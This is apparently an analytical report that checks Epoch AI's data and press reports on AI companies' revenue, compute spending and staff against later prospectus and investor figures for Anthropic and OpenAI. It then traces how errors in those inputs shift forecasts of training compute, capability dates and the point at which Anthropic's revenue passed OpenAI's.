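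The totals cover periods of different lengths, so comparing them directly is misleading. MiniMax's and Z.ai's totals are almost the same, but Z.ai's covers six months and MiniMax's covers nine. At a constant rate of spending, Z.ai's expenses for a full year would be about $620 million and MiniMax's about $420 million. By that measure, Anthropic spent about 16 times as much as Z.ai and 23 times as much as MiniMax.

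Epoch gives page numbers for the Chinese figures, so anyone can check them in the companies' own documents. The Anthropic figures are much less certain. Epoch started with The Information's report that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion for 2025, and added the two to get total expenses. The same report gave a gross margin of 40%, so the direct costs of serving customers were the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch treats all of that as compute, although it may include other costs, such as customer support. Subtracting research and serving costs from total expenses leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

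The loss figure was also EBITDA, which leaves out interest, taxes and the depreciation of equipment, so Anthropic's full accounting costs may have been higher. Epoch describes its estimates for Anthropic as somewhat speculative.

Published accounts cover only part of the Chinese industry. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that six leading Chinese AI companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of this income comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, and analysts have to separate it from the companies' other business.

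### Several articles from one source

A figure reported by several outlets may still come from a single source. Epoch AI's record of OpenAI's 52 employees in 2016 lists both the tax return and a New York Times article, but Epoch AI notes that the newspaper was probably using the same return. If so, the article adds no new evidence that the number is right.

Coverage of the Nvidia deal shows the same problem on a larger scale. On 30 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed insiders that the plan had stalled, and also claimed that Huang had privately criticized OpenAI's lack of business discipline. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia pauses ambitious 100-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI amid ‘internal concerns’* and The Decoder's *Nvidia is reportedly investing $20 billion in OpenAI* (2026) repeated these claims and credited the Journal. Bloomberg then quoted Huang's public remarks,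 and other outlets carried its story. Fortune published a version titled *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026), and Business Standard ran Wu's article under almost the same title.

The five articles draw on only two sources, the Journal's insiders and Huang's public remarks. Huang supported the insiders' account on one point when he said that Nvidia's investment wouldn't be close to $100 billion. But he called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense", so the claim about his private criticism rests on the insiders alone, however many outlets repeated it.

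Insider reports can also become outdated quickly. On 4 February, citing a person familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia would invest $20 billion and warned that the number could change. The Decoder added the new figure to its article. A month later, the final amount was $30 billion.

Epoch's own data can become part of such a chain. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* repeats Epoch's estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving users, and states both figures as fact. The financial site Longport published the same figures but kept Epoch's warning that they come from The Information and are partly speculative. The three sites together provide no evidence for the $4.1 billion beyond The Information's reporting.

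Averaging three independent reports that are each typically wrong by 20% reduces the typical error to about 12%, because some of the errors cancel out. If all three repeat one leak that is 20% too high, the average will also be 20% too high, and a researcher who enters them as three data points will calculate too narrow an error range.

Epoch reduces this risk by listing additional sources within one record instead of creating a record for each article. But the fields for second and third sources don't show whether the sources are independent. For the 17 revenue records that have a second source, users need to read the notes and articles to find out. The other 57 have at most one listed source, so an error in that source would also appear in the dataset.

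## Reported revenue checked against later evidence

Outsiders could verify few of the revenue figures in Epoch's AI Companies dataset when Epoch recorded them. In late 2026, new evidence made it possible to check some of the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published its accounts in order to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI gave its investors documents that contradicted a widely reported run rate.

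### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. The table compares the revenue in these documents with earlier figures from the company or the press.

| Period | Revenue in the prospectus | Earlier figure | Kind of earlier figure | Earlier figure ÷ prospectus |
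|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | about $1 billion | Run rate at the start of 2025 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | about $9 billion | Run rate at the end of 2025 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $4.2 billion | Forecast for the year | 0.92 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $4.5 billion | Forecast for the year | 0.98 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | $4.8 billion | Press report | 1.01 |
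| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | $10.9 billion | Company projection | 0.94 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | – | – | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | $16.8 billion | Press report | 0.99 |

Financial Express lists the annual and half-year revenue from the prospectus. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the quarterly figures in its profile *Anthropic*.

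The 2026 figures in the prospectus are probably unaudited, and so less reliable than the revenue figures for 2023 to 2025. SEC rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts but generally allow unaudited ones for part of a year.

### Reports of the same quantity

Five of the earlier figures, like those in the prospectus, measure revenue for a full quarter or year. They were off by 1% to 8%. The two reports on quarters that had already ended were the most accurate, with errors of 1.5% or less. They gave $4.8 billion for the first quarter and $16.8 billion for the third. The newsletter thezvi quoted the third-quarter figure from Bloomberg before Anthropic amended its filing.

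The other three figures were forecasts, and all were too low. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* says the Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Anthropic could make $4.2 billion that year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary of what was known before the filing, gives a projection of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Journalists may have reported these forecasts correctly, in which case Anthropic itself forecast too low.

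Press figures for Anthropic became almost exact as its share sale approached. In early September, an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put revenue at $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second. Reuters then reported revenue of $4.6 billion and a net loss of $42 billion for 2025. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* attributes these two figures to a leaked prospectus. Both match the published prospectus, which shows that the leak was genuine but isn't independent evidence of Anthropic's revenue, because the figures came from a copy of the same document.

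A table in Asianet Newsable's article also contains a much larger error. It gives "2025 revenue (projected)" as $7 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI, but the article's text gives Anthropic's sales as $4.2 billion and describes OpenAI's $20 billion as annualized. The $7 billion was probably a run rate too, and may have been correct as one, but it was 53% too high as a figure for 2025 revenue.

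### Run rates against quarterly revenue

The two largest gaps in the first table come from comparing run rates with full-year revenue. For a company growing this fast, such gaps aren't evidence of an error. A better test is to compare each run rate with four times the revenue of the nearest quarter.

| Date of run rate | Run rate | Nearest quarter | Quarterly revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | First quarter of 2025 | $1.5 billion |
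| August 2025 | $5 billion | Third quarter of 2025 | $5.5 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $8.2 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Second quarter of 2026 | $46.2 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | $67.8 billion |

(Some of the quarterly figures require subtraction. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. Morningstar's figure of $787 million for the second quarter of 2025 leaves $376 million for the first.)

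None of the five run rates looks inflated, and the remaining differences are mostly due to timing. The run rate for the start of 2025 is for a date six weeks before the middle of the first quarter, when revenue was doubling every three months. At that pace, the quarterly figure implies a run rate of about $1.04 billion on 1 January, close to the company figure quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*.

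Reuters Breakingviews, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported how Anthropic calculates its run rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). For customers who pay by use, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so the length of the month hardly affects the result. Multiplying a calendar month's sales by 12 would give 11% more for a 31-day month than for a 28-day February with the same daily sales.

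The formula allows a further check on revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic announced run rates of $14 billion on 12 February and over $30 billion on 6 April, up from about $9 billion at the end of December, according to another post by Willison (2026). If revenue grew steadily between these dates, the quarter's total would be about $4.0 billion. But each run rate averages the previous four weeks, so it reflects sales about two weeks earlier. Moving the dates back by two weeks raises the total to about $4.8 billion, compared with $4.73 billion in the prospectus.

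Mixing run rates with full-year revenue would badly distort estimates of Anthropic's growth. Its revenue grew 11.9x from 2024 to 2025, and its run rate grew about 9x during 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion. Comparing the $1 billion run rate with 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion gives growth of only 4.6x, while comparing 2024 revenue with the $9 billion run rate gives 23x.

### Losses, costs and staff

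Reports of losses are harder to compare than reports of revenue. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion. Most of the net loss came from notes that investors can exchange for shares, and it involved no cash spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that the notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and that accounting rules treat the increase as a loss for the company.

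Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 costs, which relied on The Information's reporting, can also be checked against the prospectus. Epoch estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing power. The draft prospectus gave $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, so Epoch's figure was about 7% too low.

Epoch's estimate of total expenses, $9.7 billion, was further off. The revenue and operating loss in the prospectus imply $12.6 billion. About half of the difference is a $1.5 billion legal settlement, and much of the rest is probably costs that the reported loss left out, such as depreciation. On the new figures, compute's share of Anthropic's expenses falls from 70% to 58%, about the same as at the Chinese developer MiniMax. Without the settlement, it would be 65%.

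Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170% (2.7x) in a year. That growth is between the 2.4x a year from market research firms and the 3x that Epoch derived from media reports, although those rates cover earlier periods.

Anthropic reported revenue per employee of just over $6.6 million, less than half of the $14 million that Epoch AI had calculated in May. Anthropic used revenue from the previous 12 months, which included a period when the company was much smaller. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four instead gives $12.8 million per employee, so most of the gap comes from the choice of revenue measure rather than an error in the staff count.

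### OpenAI's $70 billion run rate

Axios reported OpenAI's run rate of nearly $70 billion in late September 2026, and other outlets, including Reuters and the Financial Times, published similar figures. The Financial Times corrected it to about $50 billion on 8 October, citing financial documents shared with investors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. (The 8 September in Epoch AI's record is therefore apparently a slip for 8 October.)

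The higher figure, $68 billion, was 40% above the corrected one. Investors had estimated OpenAI's August revenue at $40 billion by adding cloud partners' sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. When OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by 70%, Business Today reports, they applied that percentage to the $40 billion, which gives the $68 billion that CNBC reported.

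A person familiar with the matter gave CNBC a different account of the correction, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The person said the higher number counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies like the chipmaker Nvidia. This doesn't fit the explanation about cloud sales well, because Nvidia isn't mainly a reseller of OpenAI's models. In both accounts, investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's.

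OpenAI's later results support the correction. On 10 November the company told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. If the run rate grew 70% during that quarter to reach $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion, and steady growth would have produced about $9.8 billion in revenue. If it had instead grown 70% to reach $70 billion, revenue would have been about $13.7 billion.

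The quarterly figures are also consistent with each other. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives an operating loss of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and an adjusted margin of −150%, which together imply revenue of $6.7 billion. Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* gives the same revenue. But all these figures come from what OpenAI told its investors, so they could share an error.

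OpenAI has not published accounts that would settle the question. It filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but then postponed the listing to 2027. The $50 billion figure is better supported than the $70 billion figure, but it has not passed the kind of test that Anthropic's figures have.

OpenAI started 2026 with a revenue run rate of $20 billion. Reaching $50 billion by the end of September means growth of 3.4x a year. The incorrect figure of $70 billion would have implied growth of 5.3x a year, a large overestimate.

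### Gross and net revenue

Investors had good reason to adjust OpenAI's figures, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, counts cloud sales at the full price. Anthropic then records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. American accounting rules allow both this method and OpenAI's narrower one.

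The difference matters more as Anthropic sells more through cloud companies. These sales made up 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express. If the cloud companies keep 20% of the price, which is an assumption, Anthropic's net revenue for the first half of 2026 would be about $14.7 billion instead of $16.3 billion. Its revenue growth from 2024 to 2025 would be 11.5x instead of 11.9x. The accounting method therefore affects comparisons between companies much more than it affects Anthropic's growth rate.

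The next table compares the two companies on a consistent basis, in billions of dollars. It again assumes that cloud companies keep 20% of Anthropic's cloud sales. It estimates OpenAI's gross revenue by multiplying the reported figure by 1.4, the ratio of the $70 billion run rate to the $50 billion one.

| Measure | Anthropic, second quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
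|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 11.6 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Both net | 10.4 | 6.7 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| Both gross | 11.6 | 9.4 | 17.0 | 14.0 |

Anthropic leads OpenAI on every measure, by 1.2x to 1.7x in the third quarter. Even if cloud companies kept half the price of the Anthropic sales they handle, Anthropic's net revenue for that quarter would be about $12.9 billion, still more than OpenAI's. The gross comparison is rougher than the net one because it relies on the investors' calculation.

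Gross revenue is better for estimating how much customers spend on a developer's models, but net revenue is better for judging whether the developer can pay for more chips. OpenAI, for example, can't spend money that Microsoft keeps.

OpenAI's definition of recurring revenue was public long before the mistake. In June 2025 a spokesperson said that the company's $10 billion in recurring revenue included subscriptions and developers' use of its models but excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and one-off deals, according to Finance News Network's *OpenAI hits US$10bn in annual recurring revenue*. Recurring revenue could therefore understate OpenAI's total revenue.

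### Whether leaks lean upward

Companies have a clear motive to make their revenue look high before they raise money. A comment in the market news service Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* describes releasing run rates through the press as a standard way to raise investors' expectations of a company's value before a listing. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

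The numbers reported for Anthropic show no upward bias. Four of the five earlier figures that measured the same thing as the prospectus were too low. Five figures are too few to establish a downward bias, since if each were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four would be too low almost a fifth of the time. Still, a company that plans to publish its accounts has reasons to be cautious. A false figure would soon be discovered and could lead to lawsuits, while a low forecast makes the eventual result look better. Anthropic projected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, and the actual profit was $974 million.

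When Anthropic announced funding rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, it gave its run rate rather than its revenue over the past year, which was much lower. All three run rates appear to have been accurate, but the choice of measure favors the company because a reader who mistook a run rate for a year's revenue would have overestimated its size.

The evidence on OpenAI is harder to interpret. The $70 billion figure appeared while the company was negotiating a funding round at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so both OpenAI and its existing investors stood to gain from it. But investors reportedly calculated that figure themselves, and the documents OpenAI gave investors contained the lower one. Nobody has shown that OpenAI spread the higher figure or meant to mislead anyone.

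Later leaks about OpenAI were unflattering, even though it was still raising money. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate had stayed at about $50 billion through the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast in February. Insiders leak for many reasons, so a forecaster can't correct for bias by subtracting a fixed percentage from every press figure.

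Checking definitions would help more than counting outlets or relying on Epoch's confidence label, neither of which would have revealed the problem with the $70 billion figure. Several respected outlets published it, and under Epoch's rules it would normally have been labeled "Likely", the same label Epoch gave the corrected figure. An analyst could have noticed that OpenAI's earlier run rates excluded partners' sales and asked whether the new one did too.

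The small errors in reports about Anthropic may also make press reports look more reliable than they usually are. Journalists follow Anthropic and OpenAI more closely than most other developers, and by mid-2026 Anthropic had a draft prospectus from which insiders could leak exact numbers. Companies that don't plan to go public have no such document, and errors in reports about them may never be discovered.

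## Forecasts built on the data

Forecasters have used data on computing power and company finances to predict the size of future AI models, when AI will be able to do certain work, and which company will earn the most. A small error in the data can become large when a forecaster extends a trend for several years. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with the outcome.

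### Training compute in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examines the physical limits on training. Epoch considered planned chip-packaging plants, new power stations, and the possibility of spreading data centers over several power networks. It found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 9,500 times GPT-4's estimated training compute, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

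Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extends the past growth in training compute of 4–5x a year. By 2030, the largest models would need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, and the cluster to train one would cost about $200 billion. Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by 1,000 gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2.5 times the amount in the earlier analysis. At 5x a year, compute would grow by that factor in less than seven months.

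The weak point is the supply of chips. Epoch expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow only 2.3x a year, more slowly than training compute. A single frontier training run already used about 2.5% of the installed total, and that share would rise every year. The table shows the share once training compute has grown 1,000-fold, if training runs don't get longer.

| Growth of the largest run | Years to 1,000x | Share of world capacity if the world grows 2.3x a year | Share if the world grows 3x a year |
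|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 5.0 | 39% | 10% |
| 5x a year | 4.3 | 70% | 22% |

No developer is likely to get 70% of the world's AI chips for one model. The last column is more realistic if the world total keeps tripling each year, as it did in 2025. Longer runs would also reduce the share needed, because fewer chips could do the same work.

The lack of a new training-compute record since Grok 4 makes the forecast harder to meet. From July 2025, training compute needed to grow 3.5x a year to reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If no model had used more compute than Grok 4 by the end of September 2026, it would need to grow 5.1x a year from then on.

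### Growth through a larger share

Leading developers can grow faster than the world's chip supply for as long as they can take a larger share of it. In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out how long that might be. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch's example, they start at 20% and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, so their share rises by a third each year:

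years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

The result depends heavily on how fast the world's computing power grows. Epoch AI later found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to 2.5x a year. The table also includes the five leading developers, which had about 38% of the total at the end of 2025.

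| Change in share | World grows 3x a year | World grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, from 20% to 40% | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, from 20% to 80% | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| Five leading developers, from 38% to 80% | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

Growth may become difficult well before a developer reaches these shares. Other customers hold much of the world's capacity under long contracts, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Serving users also competes with training for capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

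Once the leading developers can't increase their share of the world's AI computing power, theirs can grow 4x a year only if the world's total does too. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow roughly 3.1x a year (4 ÷ 1.3). The large cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. At the 3.1x rate, annual spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9% of today's world economy. Epoch thinks such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue even if spending growth slowed, because constant spending still adds chips every year.

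The world's total AI computing capacity has so far been fairly predictable. AI 2027 forecast 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for the end of 2025 and 40 million for the end of 2026. Epoch estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips took one quarter to install. With the same delay, about 39 million would be running at the end of 2026 if sales kept growing 2.5x a year. The forecast was much less accurate on electricity. It gave 15 GW for 2025, or 0.8 kW per H100e, while Epoch's later figure is 1.5 kW. A forecaster who used the lower figure to estimate how many chips the power grid could support would overestimate the number by almost a factor of two.

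### The financing question

The cloud companies' capital spending has also followed its trend. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The error was only 0.6%, but the quarter was already half over and the companies had published their plans. The same trend gives $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, which will be a harder test. In June, Epoch AI expected this spending to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or use their reserves.

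Developers have less money than the cloud companies, so they depend even more on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch has since identified almost $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments will repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion will fund five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, which the cloud company Fluidstack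 will rent for Anthropic's use. Google has promised to absorb part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power, but the case supports this only for developers with a rich supplier willing to share the risk. Just 9% of the debt lacks a supplier's support, and investors demanded a much higher interest rate for it.

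The case also predates some less favorable news. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's growth had slowed and it had returned to an operating loss. Its spending commitments have reached $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to Financial Express. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives a revenue target of $190–200 billion for 2028. Anthropic spent about 59% of its third-quarter revenue on computing. If it spent the same share of $200 billion in annual revenue, it would take more than seven years to spend $895 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments if demand for its coding products is close to its peak.

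OpenAI relies on outside money even more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion if the fourth quarter matches its $50 billion run rate.

### How input errors move a date

Compute alone understates progress, because developers also find ways to get more from each operation. Forecasters combine the two in effective compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the methods of a chosen base year. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, next year's developer needs only a third as much compute for the same result. When compute grows 5x and algorithms improve 3x, effective compute grows 15x. The time to reach a 1,000-fold gain is

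years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(compute growth × algorithmic improvement)

The table applies the formula to several growth rates. Epoch's 90% interval for compute growth is 4x to 6x. The last two rows use the range of 1x to 50x a year for algorithms, reported with work by Ho and colleagues in December 2025.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic improvement per year | Years to 1,000x | Date reached, from January 2027 |
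|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 2.55 | July 2029 |
| 5x | 6x | 2.03 | January 2029 |
| 4x | 3x | 2.78 | October 2029 |
| 6x | 3x | 2.39 | May 2029 |
| 5x | 1x | 4.29 | April 2031 |
| 5x | 50x | 1.25 | April 2028 |

Varying compute growth across its whole interval moves the forecast date by only five months, while varying algorithmic progress across its range moves it by three years. Better data on chips and training runs would therefore do little to narrow this forecast, unless researchers could also use the data to measure efficiency more precisely.

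Errors in the estimate of current compute affect forecasts less than errors in the growth rate. If compute grows 15x a year and the starting estimate is 3 times too high, a forecast of when compute will reach a given amount will be off by about five months. For a record labeled Speculative, where the estimate may be off by a factor of 31, the error could reach 15 months.

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance. Missing or doubtful compute figures make the estimate less reliable. Compute figures that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores are useless for this purpose, because that method already assumes a level of efficiency. The estimate may also depend on scale, since a technique that saves compute in small models may save less in large ones.

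The rate of progress also depends on the task. Epoch AI found that the cost of using a model at a fixed level of performance fell by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level chosen. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins contribute to falling prices, so this range doesn't measure training efficiency, but it makes a single rate of progress for all tasks look doubtful.

The formula also treats compute and algorithms as independent, although researchers need compute to test new ideas. Suppose compute growth falls from 5x to 2.5x a year. A 1,000-fold gain in compute and algorithms combined takes 3.4 years if algorithms still improve 3x a year, but 4.5 years if algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

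### From inputs to capability dates

To predict when AI will gain an ability, a forecaster needs a measure that connects inputs with useful work, because a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute doesn't correspond to any particular ability. In its 2026 timeline updates, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses revenue, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The group's proposed model, mentioned by You and Bye, relates AI companies' revenue to the automation of coding and AI research.

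Revenue is an attractive measure because customers pay more when AI does more valuable work. You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026. If a forecaster assumes that some ability will arrive when that figure reaches $1 trillion, it would arrive about two years later with growth of 3x a year, or more than three years later with 2x. Counting revenue before partners take their shares, rather than after, can change a company's figure by 40%, which moves the date by almost four months at 3x a year.

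A more basic problem is that revenue can grow even if the models don't improve. You and Bye expect that if progress stopped, revenue would still rise for some time as more people adopted existing systems. They suggest that the acceleration in 2026 may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness around the end of 2025, as ChatGPT did three years earlier. OpenAI's growth slowed to 3x in the year after the ChatGPT jump. A forecaster who assumes that the growth rate during such a jump is permanent will predict dates that are too early.

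Anthropic says that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, but the resulting speed-up depends on how much of their time programmers had spent writing code. If programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over nine-tenths of that without needing any of their time, their work takes 73% as long as before, which makes them about 1.4 times as fast. Reviewing the AI's code would reduce the gain.

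Task length has the clearest link to compute. It measures how long a skilled person would need for a task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. Both task length and compute have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can assume that if compute takes longer to double, task length will take proportionally longer too. Suppose task length doubles every four months while compute grows 5x a year. If compute growth falls to 2.5x a year, task length would double every seven months.

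| Starting from eight-hour tasks | Compute grows 5x a year | Compute grows 2.5x a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (160 hours) | 17 months | 30 months | 13 months |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 32 months | 56 months | 24 months |

The delay is longer for longer tasks because it adds up with every doubling. A compute slowdown like the one Epoch describes would therefore affect forecasts of AI that can do a year's work the most. The assumption of strict proportion may be too pessimistic, since algorithms could keep improving at their old pace. If they kept improving 3x a year and task length followed effective compute, AI would reach month-long tasks in 23 months instead of 30.

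### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

In February 2026 Epoch AI published a forecast that is much easier to grade. It fitted an exponential trend to the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from when each company first reported $1 billion. Anthropic had grown 10x a year (90% interval 8x to 12x) and OpenAI 3.4x (3.3x to 3.6x). The trends crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date from February 2026 to April 2027.

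The trends fitted the past data almost perfectly, but Epoch also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7x a year since July 2025. A statistical test moderately favored this slower trend, which had Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's in December 2026. The companies themselves expected even slower growth. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for about 2.2x in 2026, and Anthropic projected 4x or less.

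Anthropic overtook OpenAI in annualized revenue just over a month after the forecast. In early April it announced a run rate above $30 billion, up from $19 billion about a month earlier, according to Muppidi's *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year*. The two companies' combined run rate was about $55 billion at the end of March, according to You and Bye, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI. If Anthropic grew steadily between its two announcements, it passed $25 billion in late March.

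OpenAI had $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter, a billion more than Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for cloud sales differently, which could affect the conclusion. The table again assumes that cloud companies keep 20% of Anthropic's cloud sales and that OpenAI's gross revenue is 1.4 times its reported revenue.

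| Basis | Anthropic's revenue ÷ OpenAI's, first quarter | Second quarter | Estimated crossing of the run rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.83 | 1.72 | Late March 2026 |
| Both net | 0.75 | 1.56 | End of March |
| Both gross | 0.59 | 1.23 | Around the end of April |

The choice of accounting method changes the crossing date by about a month but doesn't change the conclusion. On a gross basis, OpenAI would have stayed ahead in the second quarter only if its partners had kept an additional amount equal to 73% of its reported revenue.

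Epoch correctly predicted that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI, and the date fell within its interval. But on the reported figures, its central estimate was more than four months late, and the companies crossed at $25 billion instead of the predicted $43 billion. The interval was also wide, at fourteen months, for an event that was already close. Epoch had warned that the interval covered only statistical noise in the data, but the main error came from Anthropic more than tripling its run rate in a single quarter.

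The simple trend still did better than the alternatives. The version that included the recent slowdown, which the statistical test had favored, missed by almost nine months. In mid-December, Anthropic projected a run rate of $32 billion at the end of 2026, but it almost reached that level in April. Companies have reasons to budget cautiously, so their internal plans may be a poor guide to growth.

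Extending the spurt would have produced a larger forecasting error than missing it. Tripling every quarter means 81-fold growth in a year, which would have taken Anthropic from $30 billion in April to about $800 billion by the end of 2026. The Straits Times reported that its quarterly revenue growth instead fell from more than 140% to 47%. PYMNTS says investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion. That must be a run rate, since Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33 billion. A run rate of $74 billion would mean growth of about 8x during 2026, which is between the two rates Epoch had fitted.

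OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, in line with Epoch's trend of 3.4x growth per year. The trend implied a run rate of $61 billion by the end of November, but OpenAI's was reportedly still $50 billion.

### Millions of employees by 2033

The online analysis of economic inputs that estimated Anthropic's staff growth at 2.4x a year also extended that growth into the 2030s. It projected 11,000 employees in July 2027, 160,000 in 2030 and 2.4 million in 2033, more than Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has today. At the 3x annual growth that Epoch's media reports implied, the 2033 figure was 9.4 million. The same method projected that Anthropic would raise more capital by 2033 than all the wealth in the world.

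The author called these extrapolations reckless and used them to ask how long the trends could last. They are useful for that purpose because they show that Anthropic's staff growth has to slow before 2033. They don't show when the slowdown will start or whether AI progress will slow with it.

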